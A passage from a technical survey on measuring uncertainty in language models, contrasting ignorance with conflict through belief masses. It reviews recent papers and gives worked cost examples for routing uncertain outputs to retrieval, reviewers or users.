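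| Almost no evidence | 0.15, 0.15, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.02 | 2.71 | 0.57 |
| Strong evidence for "allowed" | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 1.10 | below 0.001 |

The scores separate the first two cases well. Huang and colleagues define ignorance as the mass on Θ, and a mass cannot exceed 1. However, their ignorance score adds up one such mass for every token, so its maximum is the vocabulary size and it is not strictly a belief mass. Each term is the plausibility a token keeps after the evidence against it is counted, so the sum is roughly the number of tokens that remain plausible.

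This explains the odd result in the last row. Nothing counts against "allowed", so that token adds a full 1 to the score, and a well-supported answer gets a higher ignorance score than a contested one. One token matters much less in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Still, the score can only rank cases, and a team could not reuse a cut-off designed for the mass on Θ.

### Tests on four vision-language models

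Huang and colleagues tested the scores on four small vision-language models by measuring how well each score ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. They used four kinds of input: questions that tempt a model to report things that are not in the image (hallucinations), attempts to obtain harmful content, images with tiny changes designed to mislead the model, and unfamiliar images, such as blurred pictures or pictures in the style of Van Gogh. The average AUROC was 0.812 for the conflict score and 0.783 for the ignorance score, compared with 0.707 for HiddenDetect, the best of five rival methods.

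They conclude that hallucinations mainly reflect conflict and failures on unfamiliar images mainly reflect ignorance. The table shows the AUROC for these two kinds of input, along with predictive entropy, an ordinary score based on the answer's token probabilities.

| Input | Score | DeepSeek | Qwen | InternVL | MoF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Conflict | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.611 | 0.855 | 0.761 |
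| Hallucinations | Ignorance | 0.716 | 0.591 | 0.768 | 0.553 | 0.657 |
| Hallucinations | Predictive entropy | 0.771 | 0.742 | 0.755 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| Unfamiliar images | Conflict | 0.809 | 0.996 | 0.791 | 0.979 | 0.894 |
| Unfamiliar images | Ignorance | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.795 | 0.999 | 0.948 |
| Unfamiliar images | Predictive entropy | 0.690 | 0.779 | 0.564 | 0.630 | 0.666 |

The averages support this conclusion better than the individual models do. With InternVL, the ignorance score does much better than the conflict score on hallucinations, the reverse of the average result. On unfamiliar images, the two scores are almost equal for three of the models, so most of the average gap comes from DeepSeek. Both scores do much better than entropy on unfamiliar images, but on hallucinations the conflict score beats entropy by an average of only 0.019.

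The hallucination tests also included both questions about whether an object was present, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and questions about relations between things. On the relation questions, the conflict score was close to chance for DeepSeek (0.518) and Qwen (0.501), and the ignorance score was at least slightly better for all four models. So hallucination may be linked to conflict only on questions about objects, and even then not for every model.

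On a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the method lost most of its advantage. The conflict score averaged 0.737, compared with 0.728 for HiddenDetect, and slightly outperformed the ignorance score on unfamiliar images (0.731 against 0.714). For hallucinations on this model, flagging an answer when either score was high classified 87.3% of answers correctly, compared with 85.1% for the conflict score alone and 85.9% for the ignorance score alone. The two scores therefore overlap heavily, but each detects some errors that the other misses.

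A router would have to compare the two scores on a single output and infer what went wrong, and these tests don't show whether it could. A high AUROC on hallucinations means that a score detects errors on questions of that kind. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores for each kind of input against the rest and found a clear separation only in certain layers of the models. The datasets also don't record the cause of each error. A model that reports a chair beside an empty table may have evidence both for and against the chair, or it may have too little visual detail and be guessing from the table.

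### The probability of answers nobody sampled

Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and groups them by meaning, needs only the model's outputs and their probabilities. But five sampled answers may account for most of the model's probability or very little of it, and the usual calculation scales their probabilities to sum to 1 either way. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use belief masses to retain the probability that the sampled answers don't cover.

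In their example, the question is whose coronation William Walton wrote the march *Crown Imperial* for. The model gives five answers: George VI (in two spellings), Queen Elizabeth II, "Queen Elizabeth" and Edward VIII. The table shows two scenarios that differ only in the total probability of these answers.

| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Queen Elizabeth II | 0.10 | 0.05 |
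| "Queen Elizabeth" | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Edward VIII | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Answers not sampled | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.55 bits | 1.55 bits |
| Evidential semantic entropy | 1.83 bits | 2.20 bits |

Semantic entropy is the same in both scenarios, because scaling gives George VI 0.625 and each of the others 0.125 either way. (The paper prints the value as 2.)

The new method uses a separate model to check which answers imply which others. "Queen Elizabeth II" implies "Queen Elizabeth", but not the reverse, because the vaguer answer could mean Elizabeth I. The method therefore puts the vaguer answer's mass on a set of two candidates, Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. With George VI, Edward VIII and "anyone else", this makes five candidates. The method assigns the probability of the unsampled answers to Θ, the set of all five, because those answers could mean any of them.

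The last step converts the masses to pignistic probabilities and computes their entropy. In the first scenario, the probability of George VI is 0.50 plus a fifth of the 0.20 on Θ, or 0.54. In the second, it is 0.25 plus a fifth of the 0.60 on Θ, or 0.37. The probabilities are more even in the second scenario, so the entropy is higher.

This last step merges ignorance and conflict again, although the masses had kept them apart. Two older measures would preserve the distinction:

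ignorance: Σ m(A) log₂ |A|

conflict: −Σ m(A) log₂ Pl(A)

The ignorance measure, by Dubois and Prade, grows as mass moves to larger sets. The conflict measure, by Yager, grows when mass lies on answers that the rest of the mass makes implausible. From the first scenario to the second, ignorance rises from 0.56 to 1.44 and conflict falls from 0.70 to 0.14, while the merged score rises only moderately. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tried replacing their final step with each measure, and each was worse than the merged score at predicting errors. This would be expected if both kinds of uncertainty cause errors, and the separate measures could still be useful for deciding what to do about a case.

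The main experiments tested ten models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four sets of questions each. The new score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 37 of the 40 experiments. The average gain was only about 0.02, which is within the margin of error for most single experiments, but a lead this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. The probability of the unsampled answers was a good score by itself and outperformed the full method in six of the 40 experiments.

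A model can leave much of its probability unsampled without lacking knowledge. One that knows 40 desert animals could give five correct answers and still leave most of its probability unsampled. Drawing 50 answers instead of five would reduce the unsampled probability without adding to the model's knowledge. Longer answers also tend to leave more probability unsampled, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. When asked which mountain's peak is farthest from the centre of the Earth, Falcon-40B answered "Mount Everest" and left 99.8% of its probability unsampled. The model was wrong (the answer is Chimborazo), but a figure that high may partly reflect long answers or the many ways of wording them. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues recommend the method only for short answers. It also requires token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

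Images cause a different problem for sampling. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that vision-language models often repeat the same confident answer when an image is ambiguous. The model's internal representation of the image favours one reading, so random choices between tokens produce little variety in the answers, and semantic entropy is too low. Rewording the question produces more variety, but much of it comes from the new wording rather than the image.

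One method makes small changes to the image but not the question. It groups the model's answers by meaning and measures how far apart the groups are, giving more weight to more probable groups. On five models and five sets of questions about images, it estimated uncertainty better than earlier methods. A high score may still come from either ignorance or conflict, because small changes could flip the answer for a photo too blurred to make out or for an ambiguous drawing.

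### A model that outputs sets of tokens

Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Random-Set Large Language Models*, build the distinction between ignorance and conflict into the model. In their example, an ordinary model completing "Joe likes to play" might give "baseball" and "basketball" a probability of 0.5 each. Their model can put all its mass on the pair to represent ignorance of which sport Joe likes, or split its mass between the two words to represent that either would be a valid continuation.

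A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so the model uses only a small selection of them. A clustering program sorts the tokens into 8,000 groups with similar internal representations, on the theory that a model is most likely to confuse similar tokens. The final layer has 40,000 outputs, one for each token and one for each group. "Baseball" and "basketball" might well share a group, but "baseball" and "chess" probably would not, so the model could not express ignorance between those two.

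Each output is a belief between 0 and 1. During training, the target is 1 for the next token and for the group that contains it, and 0 for everything else. The mass on a group is its belief minus the masses of its members, and any mass left over goes to Θ. Training also penalizes negative masses and totals above 1.

Training on these targets never rewards a model for expressing ignorance. Suppose "baseball" and "basketball" each follow the sentence half the time in the training text. The loss is lowest when the belief is 0.5 for each word and 1 for the pair, so the mass on the pair is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A model that learned its task perfectly would never put mass on a group, however few examples it had seen. Evidential networks have a similar problem, because ordinary labels don't specify the right amount of evidence. In practice, a group's belief won't exactly equal the sum of its members'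 beliefs, and the mismatch may well be larger on unfamiliar text, but that would be a side effect of imperfect training.

Mubashar and colleagues retrained the final layers of three models, along with small adapters. The retrained Llama 2 answered 89.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for an ordinary version that had the same training. The equivalent figures were 93.0% and 91.6% for Mistral, and 91.8% and 87.6% for Phi-2. These gains are useful, but they don't show that the sets measure ignorance.

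The closest thing to a test of ignorance was pairing passages with questions about other passages. For the new version of Llama 2, this raised the average gap between a token's upper and lower probability from 0.13 to 0.28. For the ordinary version, it raised entropy from 0.39 to 0.90. Relative to the variation between questions, the two increases are about equally large. When random options replaced the real ones in multiple-choice questions, the gap rose only from 0.00 to 0.02. The experiments did not include other uncertainty methods such as semantic entropy, so there is little evidence so far that the sets reveal more than an ordinary score. The later work on credal sets by two of the same researchers compares several adapters and has much better tests.

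### Asking for lower and upper probabilities

Asking the model would be far simpler. The most basic way is to give it an option to decline to answer, but this worked poorly when Huang and colleagues added "None of the above" to multiple-choice questions about images. Qwen chose it 0.27% of the time and InternVL never did. Telling the models to choose it when unsure raised the rates to only about 5% for Qwen and 0.5% for InternVL.

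Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, ask for more detail. One prompt has the model set a price for a bet on each candidate answer, with prices that sum to one dollar. These prices work like ordinary probabilities, and their entropy measures how open the question is. A second prompt asks for the smallest probability the model considers plausible for each answer and the largest it considers defensible. If the lower probabilities sum to more than 1, the program asks again. The measure of ignorance is then:

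1 − sum of the lower probabilities

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for both the party photograph and the damaged file. For the photograph, its lower probabilities might be 0.47, 0.37 and 0.08, which leaves 0.08 unassigned. For the file, they might be 0.10, 0.05 and 0, which leaves 0.85 unassigned.

To check whether real models behave like this, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini infer from examples a hidden rule for transforming words. They could vary each kind of uncertainty separately, because randomly changing letters to lower case made several outputs acceptable, while adding examples gave the model more evidence about the rule. As they changed more of the letters, the entropy of the prices rose steadily but the ignorance measure hardly changed. When they kept the share of changed letters at 25% and added examples, the ignorance measure fell along with the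 model's error rate. When they simply asked the model for a confidence figure, its stated uncertainty stayed high even after it had become much more accurate.

This is better evidence of separation than the AUROC results for vision-language models, because the experiment changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. But the task was artificial, and having several acceptable outputs is more like being asked to "Name a desert animal" than like being given two sources that contradict each other.

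Across three sets of real questions with one right answer, the ignorance measure predicted Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors better than an ordinary confidence figure did, with an average AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.70, but for GPT-5 both averaged 0.80. The betting prices detected ambiguous questions better than the rival methods did. When a set contained both ambiguous and clear questions, multiplying the two measures predicted errors better than ordinary confidence did for both models. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can't report an ambiguity if it doesn't recognise the alternative answers. They also have to assume that the model's numbers are roughly rational.

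### Asking what kind of uncertainty it is

A router could ask the model why it can't answer instead of using numerical scores. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* with more than 3,500 questions and 18 models. Each model had to reason about the question and then either answer it, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or lacked information, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question had an answer that was beyond the model's abilities. "Data Uncertain" suggests asking the user for clarification, and "Model Uncertain" suggests using search or another tool.

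Some questions were unanswerable by design, such as maths problems with a necessary figure removed, and "Data Uncertain" was always the correct reply to these. "Model Uncertain" was correct when a model failed on an answerable question, so the right reply depended on the model. Many of the answerable knowledge questions normally require a web search, which the models were not allowed to use, so accuracy was low. The table gives some of the models' F1 scores, out of 100, for the two replies.

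| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Data Uncertain | Model Uncertain | Reasoning: accuracy | Data Uncertain | Model Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 78.2 | 66.6 | 38.1% | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3% | 74.2 | 67.4 | 62.5% | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3% | 72.0 | 29.0 | 89.8% | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.4% | 69.8 | 48.9 | 76.6% | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0% | 73.2 | 53.2 | 78.9% | 70.4 | 84.8 |
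| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 14.4% | 67.9 | 40.5 | 80.0% | 68.1 | 0.0 |

On knowledge questions, all of these models were better at flagging problems with the question than at flagging their own limits. Accuracy did not predict how well they flagged their limits. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly in both halves of the test, but it was the worst in the table at flagging its own limits on knowledge questions. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before it answers, never correctly answered "Model Uncertain" on the reasoning tasks.

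Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning leads a model to expect a solution, so when it fails, it attributes the failure to the question. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini also reasons at length and scored highest for this reply on reasoning tasks. Newer models may well do better than any of these.

It seems that models can be trained to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models on rewritten maths problems, rewarding them more for naming the right kind of uncertainty than for giving a wrong answer. Both models became better at this, on knowledge questions as well as maths, without losing accuracy. Asking for the kind of uncertainty also reduced accuracy no more than offering a plain "I don't know" did.

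The two replies don't correspond exactly to ignorance and conflict. "Model Uncertain" covers ignorance, where the model lacks facts, but it also covers proofs that are too difficult for a model that has all the information it needs. "Data Uncertain" covers unclear questions such as "When did she resign?" Neither reply clearly covers two reliable sources that contradict each other. A model could therefore get a perfect score on this test and still mishandle the party photograph.

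### Confident errors that never vary

All of these signals come from the model's own workings, and a model can be wrong without any internal sign of it. Tiejin Chen, Longchao Da and colleagues make this a general objection in *Position* (2026), a different paper from the 2025 one with the same short title. They argue that most uncertainty scores for language models are a form of clustering. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how well the sampled answers agree, but they can all agree on a wrong one. Chen, Da and colleagues extend the argument to scores based on the similarity between answers, and to asking a model whether its own answer is true.

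They also found that the questions ranked as most uncertain differ from score to score. They ranked a set of questions by three scores for the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, and compared the most uncertain 30% on each list. Their figures imply that the lists based on semantic entropy and the model's own assessment shared about 37% of their questions, compared with 30% expected by chance. The two most similar lists shared about 58%. The choice of score may therefore strongly affect which questions reach a reviewer.

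The objection is correct for errors that never vary, and it also applies to any attempt to separate ignorance from conflict, because a stable error shows signs of neither. But describing the scores as "blind to factual reality" is too strong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between about 0.65 and 0.88 in the 40 short-answer experiments, so agreement between answers is clearly related to correctness.

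Some errors that look stable across samples still show uncertainty on another measure. When asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, Falcon-40B answered "Charles Dickens" instead of Wilkie Collins, and all its sampled answers meant the same thing. Its semantic entropy was 0, but the evidential version was 0.47, because about a fifth of the probability was on answers the sample missed. This is weak evidence, since the model's correct answer to another question, "albedo", also had a semantic entropy of 0 and scored 0.28 on the evidential version. Changing the image, as Ta and colleagues do, can also unsettle an answer that looks stable.

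Chen, Da and colleagues exempt ensembles of separately trained models from their criticism. They also exempt probes trained on right and wrong answers, such as the one Alves and Vermeersch tested, and recommend this approach because it uses information from outside the model. A probe can recognise a stable error if similar errors were in its training data.

Training a probe on labels of right and wrong would still not enable it to distinguish ignorance from conflict, because a wrong answer gets the same label whether the model lacked a fact or had two contradictory ones. The probe would need examples labelled with what was missing, as in the unanswerable maths problems, or with what settled each case, such as a search, a clearer image or a decision about the policy.

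## Choosing where to send an uncertain output

Records of what settled past cases would also help a platform decide whether the damaged file and the party photograph belong in different queues. The argument for separate queues depends on three claims: ignorance and conflict have different remedies, the remedies differ in cost or success, and a system can tell the two apart. If any of these is false, the platform might as well treat every deferred case the same way.

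A case of ignorance needs new evidence, which might come from a search, the original file, a sharper photograph, or a stronger model that can supply the missing fact. In a case of conflict, the evidence is already there, and somebody has to weigh it or decide what the question means. That could be the user who asked, a person with authority over the policy, or a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's label. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns against confusing the two. Retrieval can't fix a request that leaves out what the user wants, and asking users for facts they may not know wastes the interaction.

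But ignorance and conflict don't each have a single reliable remedy. New evidence can sometimes end a conflict, and retrieval can turn ignorance into conflict if it returns documents that contradict each other. A platform therefore needs to know how often each remedy works on each kind of case, and what it costs.

### An example with costs

Suppose that half of the deferred cases are ignorance and half are conflict, and that the model's label has a 0.5 chance of being right in all of them. An error costs 50, as before. Retrieval costs 1, one reviewer costs 5, and a panel of policy experts costs 12. (All these figures are invented.)

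Retrieval settles 80% of ignorance cases but only 2% of conflict cases, and 2% of the answers it settles are wrong. One reviewer gets 5% of ignorance cases and 40% of conflict cases wrong. The panel also gets 5% of ignorance cases wrong, but only 10% of conflict cases.

If the platform knows the kind, it can try retrieval on a case of ignorance and send what remains to one reviewer. It can send a case of conflict straight to the panel. The average costs are:

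ignorance: 1 + 0.8 × (0.02 × 50) + 0.2 × (5 + 0.05 × 50) = 3.30

conflict: 12 + 0.10 × 50 = 17

The table compares this with policies that treat every case alike.

| Policy | Ignorance | Conflict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the model's label | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| One reviewer | 7.50 | 25.00 | 16.25 |
| Panel | 14.50 | 17.00 | 15.75 |
| Retrieval, then one reviewer | 3.30 | 25.52 | 14.41 |
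| Retrieval, then panel | 4.70 | 17.68 | 11.19 |
| Route by kind | 3.30 | 17.00 | 10.15 |

Routing by kind costs the least, but it saves only 1.04 per case over the best uniform policy. Most of the benefit comes from trying retrieval first and having a good panel, neither of which requires measuring ignorance or conflict.

Mistaking one kind for the other is expensive by comparison. A case of ignorance sent to the panel costs 14.50 instead of 3.30, and a case of conflict sent to retrieval and then one reviewer costs 25.52 instead of 17. If both mistakes are equally likely, the average mistake adds 9.86. Routing by kind therefore loses its advantage once the platform misjudges about 10% of cases, and staying below that rate is demanding. If the scores used to tell the kinds apart followed a bell curve for each kind, with equal widths, they would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to keep errors to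 that level.

The accuracy required depends heavily on the cost of retrieval. At a cost of 1, the platform loses little by trying retrieval on every case, including the conflict cases where it almost never works. If retrieval costs 4, perhaps because it means bothering the uploader, routing saves 2.54 per case, and the platform can misjudge about a quarter of cases before that saving disappears.

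A sensible router also wouldn't commit to a kind when it is unsure. Let q be the probability that a case is ignorance. With the original prices, the cheapest choice is:

q above 0.85: retrieval, then one reviewer

q between 0.06 and 0.85: retrieval, then the panel

q below 0.06: straight to the panel

This extends Chow's rule to several destinations. If q is accurate, the router does no worse on average than the best uniform policy, and a weak detector leaves most cases in the middle band. In this example, the 10% limit applies only to a router that always picks one kind. But q has to be calibrated, and so far the scores for ignorance and conflict mostly just rank outputs.

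### Asking the user or checking the records

The most direct tests of routing come from customer-service agents, which must choose between asking the user and looking something up. This choice resembles the distinction between ignorance and conflict but doesn't match it exactly. When a request is unclear, the agent is ignorant of what the user means, but more evidence about the world won't remove that ignorance.

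*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who wants a later flight. One agent asks for a ticket number that it could have looked up. Another finds the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight.

Their router has a language model propose several readings of the customer's goal. For each reading, the model gives probabilities for the agent's next action. The router then calculates:

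user-side uncertainty = entropy of the average probabilities − average entropy within each reading

world-side uncertainty = average entropy within each reading

The first formula is the mutual information used for ensembles, with readings in place of models. The table shows two simple cases with two possible actions, A and B.

| First reading | Second reading | User-side | World-side | Next step |
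|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain | B certain | 1 bit | 0 bits | Ask the customer |
| A and B equally likely | A and B equally likely | 0 bits | 1 bit | Check the records |

The total is 1 bit in both cases, so an ordinary entropy score could not tell them apart. If the user-side figure is above a threshold, the router asks the customer. Otherwise, it decides whether to check the records. The user-side figure comes first because what to look up may depend on what the customer wants.

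In a simulation of retail and airline customer service, the method completed 28.2% of tasks, 4.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took 2.2 fewer steps. The agent was a small model, Qwen3-8B, which partly explains the low success rate. The gain amounts to only a handful of the 165 tasks, and it can't be attributed to routing alone, because Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to write better questions. Li and colleagues also classified 19,022 steps from the simulation by what was missing, and 89.1% concerned facts that the agent could check for itself. With a mix like that, checking is the natural default, and a router is useful for finding the exceptions.

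*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a simpler method. At each step, the agent gives one number for its confidence in the next action and another for its uncertainty about the request. "Find me a shirt" leaves out the size and colour, so uncertainty about the request should be high. If the request is precise but there are many similar products to choose from, that should mainly lower the agent's confidence in the action. The agent has to ask the user for clarification if its uncertainty about the request reaches a threshold.

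On simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified, this increased the F1 score for asking at the right times by 73% over an agent that reported a single confidence figure, and by 36% over one that also kept a record of its earlier confidence. Both increases are averages over five models. They show that the agents recognised unclear requests more reliably, but they don't measure whether the agents finished more tasks.

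Timing also matters, because asking what "later" means is of little use after the agent has booked the flight. The survey of agents calls for uncertainty scores that rise while recovery is still possible.

### What a clarifying question is worth

A model can ask for clarification without first attempting an answer. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) have a model list possible clarifications of a question, then group those with the same meaning and compute the entropy across the groups. For "When did the series The Office end?", the model might produce three clarifications about the American series and one about the British one, which gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.81 bits.

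The usual approach also answers each clarified question and compares the answers. Nahum and colleagues argue that the model's own ignorance affects this comparison. A model that knows only one of the two dates might give it for both series, which hides the ambiguity. Their best version, which doesn't use answers, generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens than the best method that does. Neither detected ambiguous inputs well, with average AUROCs of 0.63 for their version and 0.61 for the method that uses answers.

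They then used the scores to decide when to request clarification of questions from AmbigQA. They set the threshold so that at least 70% of the requests in a validation set concerned ambiguous questions. After each request, the answering model received the clarified question. The table compares this policy with two extremes.

| Policy | Share of questions it asks about | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
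| Never ask | 0% | 65.9% |
| Ask above the threshold | 13.3% | 68.3% |
| Always ask | 100% | 74.0% |

Asking about 13.3% of questions chosen at random would add about 1.1 percentage points on average, so using the score to choose them roughly doubles the gain per request. Per 1,000 questions, the selective policy makes 133 requests and gains 24 correct answers. If each error costs 50, this is worthwhile when a request costs less than about 9. Asking about the other 867 questions would gain 57 more correct answers, which is worthwhile only if a request costs less than about 3.30. These figures assume the user can always supply the missing detail.

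Ignoring the answers can also lead to pointless clarifying questions. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could mean height measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip of the spire, but both readings may give the same building. Nahum and colleagues still count this as ambiguity because the difference might matter later in the conversation. The customer-service router would not request clarification, because both readings lead to the same action. The router's rule seems better for deciding where to send a single output, provided the answers agree for a good reason and not because the model is repeating the only one it learned.

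### Retrieving first and asking afterwards

*InfoGatherer* handles medical and legal questions where the user has left out important facts. It retrieves documents at the start and uses them to build a network that links possible answers to observable facts. After that, it only asks questions, rather than choosing between retrieving and asking at each turn.

Suppose a patient has a sore throat and a cough, and the candidates are allergy, flu and COVID. For each question it could ask, such as whether the patient has lost their sense of smell, the system works out how each possible reply would change the masses. It tries to reduce two quantities:

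nonspecificity: Σ m(A) log₂ (2^|A| − 1)

discord: −Σ m(A) log₂ m(A)

A mass of 1 on {flu, COVID} has a nonspecificity of 1.58 and no discord. Masses of 0.5 on flu and 0.5 on COVID have no nonspecificity and a discord of 1. The system reduces nonspecificity (ignorance) first, and turns to discord (conflict) once nonspecificity has fallen below a set level.

However, it combines evidence with Yager's rule, which moves conflict to Θ and so counts it as nonspecificity. If two textbooks flatly contradict each other, the system responds as if it had very little evidence. That does no harm if the patient can supply a fact that settles the matter. But if the textbooks disagree about what the patient's symptoms mean, more questions about symptoms may not help, and a specialist would be a better choice.

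The system stops when the pignistic probability of one answer reaches 0.85, and abstains if that hasn't happened after 15 turns. With four possible answers and the rest of the mass on Θ, the leading answer needs a mass of at least 0.8 to reach this threshold. The system uses this single threshold to decide whether to answer, and uses nonspecificity and discord to choose what to ask.

A version that uses ordinary probabilities instead of masses serves as a comparison. The table shows the share of questions each version got right, with the average number of turns in brackets.

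| Questions | Model | Probabilities | Masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-5 nano | 61.3% (6.2) | 66.5% (5.9) |
| Legal | Qwen3 32B | 57.9% (5.7) | 64.3% (5.4) |
| Medical | GPT-5 nano | 67.5% (8.3) | 69.3% (7.4) |
| Medical | Qwen3 32B | 64.2% (8.0) | 68.1% (7.1) |

The version using masses did better every time and took slightly fewer turns. When the documents gave no figure, the probability version treated the missing evidence as evidence for an even split. A language model that had the missing facts simulated the users, so they were probably more helpful than real patients.

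When GPT-5 nano wrote its own reference document instead of retrieving one, accuracy on medical questions rose from 69.3% to 74.6%. On legal questions, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.1% and the conversations became longer. How well a remedy works can therefore depend on the subject as much as on the kind of uncertainty.

### Conflict between voice and words

Separate sources make conflict easier to measure. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (Usama and Jung, 2026) classifies the emotions of actors in recorded conversations. One network processes the sound and another the transcript, and each produces masses from evidence counts. The system combines these masses with Dempster's rule and also records κ, the conflict mass, so there is a record of the disagreement when a sarcastic remark pairs cheerful words with an angry tone.

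They ranked the recordings for review by each of several scores and counted how many of the system's errors fell in the first 20% of each ranking.

| Score | Errors in the reviewed 20% |
|---|---|
| Random order | 20.1% |
| Entropy | 58.3% |
| κ, without training on errors | 71.2% |
| κ, partly trained on errors | 80.2% |
| Separate error predictor | 80.9% |

The full system labels 84.3% of recordings correctly, so about 157 labels in 1,000 are wrong. Reviewing the 200 recordings with the highest κ would find about 126 of those errors. The other 800 labels would be about 96% accurate.

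The third row is the best evidence that conflict itself is informative, because that version of κ used no information about errors. In the fourth row, training penalised the system whenever it made an error with κ below 0.5, so κ partly learned to predict errors. It then did about as well as a purpose-built error predictor.

Usama and Jung also checked whether κ reflects real disagreement between voice and words by having people rate the mismatch in 300 recordings without seeing the system's outputs. κ had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the error predictor. Few studies test so directly whether a score measures the kind of uncertainty it is named for. However, a correlation of 0.57 is still some way short of the accuracy needed in the cost example.

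Even a true conflict doesn't always call for a panel. In one recording, κ was 0.58 because loud background music had corrupted the sound. A cleaner recording, the usual remedy for ignorance, would probably help more than an expert in emotions.

Reviewing by κ alone would also miss cases of ignorance. If the sound is missing, the system sets the sound evidence to zero and puts all of that source's mass on Θ. κ is then exactly 0, so the recording goes last in the review queue, even though accuracy without sound was only 71.2%. The combined mass on Θ rises from an average of 0.14 to 0.39, so a platform with unreliable recordings would need to watch both κ and the mass on Θ.

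### Masses made from single probabilities

A belief mass is only as informative as the numbers behind it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Audit Risk Assessment*, use three models to predict whether a company will have to correct its published accounts. One reads the management's commentary, one uses financial ratios and one reads the auditors' notes on difficult matters. Each model gives a probability p of high risk, and the system converts it into masses using its entropy H:

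mass on high risk = p × (1 − H)

mass on low risk = (1 − p) × (1 − H)

mass on Θ = H

The system flags a company for human review if κ between any two models exceeds 0.3. The table applies the formulas to some pairs of probabilities.

| Probabilities of high risk | Mass on Θ | κ | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.47 and 0.47 | 0.23 | No |
| 0.92 and 0.08 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.305 | Yes |
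| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.29 and 0.29 | 0.46 | Yes |
| 0.95 and 0.50 | 0.29 and 1 | 0 | No |

Two models at 0.90 and 0.10 plainly disagree, but the rule lets them through. The larger problem is that the mass on Θ is just the entropy of one probability, so a model that gives 0.50 because the report is nearly empty gets the same masses as one that gives 0.50 because the report contains strong evidence for both answers.

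The formula can even treat a lack of information as evidence of low risk. About 8% of the companies in the data had to correct their accounts, so a model with no information about a particular company should give a probability of about 0.08. The formula converts that probability into a mass of 0.55 on low risk. If another model gives 0.92, the system reports a conflict, even though the first model has no information about the company.

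The masses can still be a good way to combine the models, because they give less weight to probabilities near 0.5. Replacing them with a simple average reduced the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.758 and increased the average gap between probability and outcome from 0.052 to 0.081. But another formula that gives more weight to confident models might have done as well, and the comparison didn't include one.

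The pattern of the models' predictions was also informative. Of the companies that all three models rated high risk, 52% had to correct their accounts, compared with 25% of those rated high risk only by the model that read the auditors' notes and 5% of those that all three rated low risk. An auditor could see these patterns in the three probabilities without using masses. Wang and colleagues don't report how many companies the rule flagged, or whether auditors made better decisions about them.

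### Documents that contradict each other

Language models can be very confident in their answers even when the evidence openly conflicts. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. The table gives the average accuracy for each arrangement.

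| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

Retrieving both pages never helped the models, and when the incorrect page came first, they did worse than with no documents. The cost example, in which only 2% of the answers settled by retrieval are wrong, looks optimistic by comparison.

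Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11% and 25% of answers, depending on the model. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with one order and "no" with the other, both times with a confidence that rounds to 1.000. Either answer would pass a confidence threshold. Running the model a second time with the pages swapped would reveal this conflict.

Han and colleagues took a different approach and trained a detector to predict r, the probability that an answer is confidently wrong. The detector uses the model's confidence and related scores, along with numerical representations of the question and the pages. They then ranked the answers by:

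score = 0.5 × confidence − 0.5 × r

The table shows how much this improved selective accuracy over confidence alone, in percentage points.

| Documents | 75% coverage | 50% coverage | 25% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect page only | 7.2 | 20.4 | 33.4 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 3.6 | 10.4 | 14.4 |

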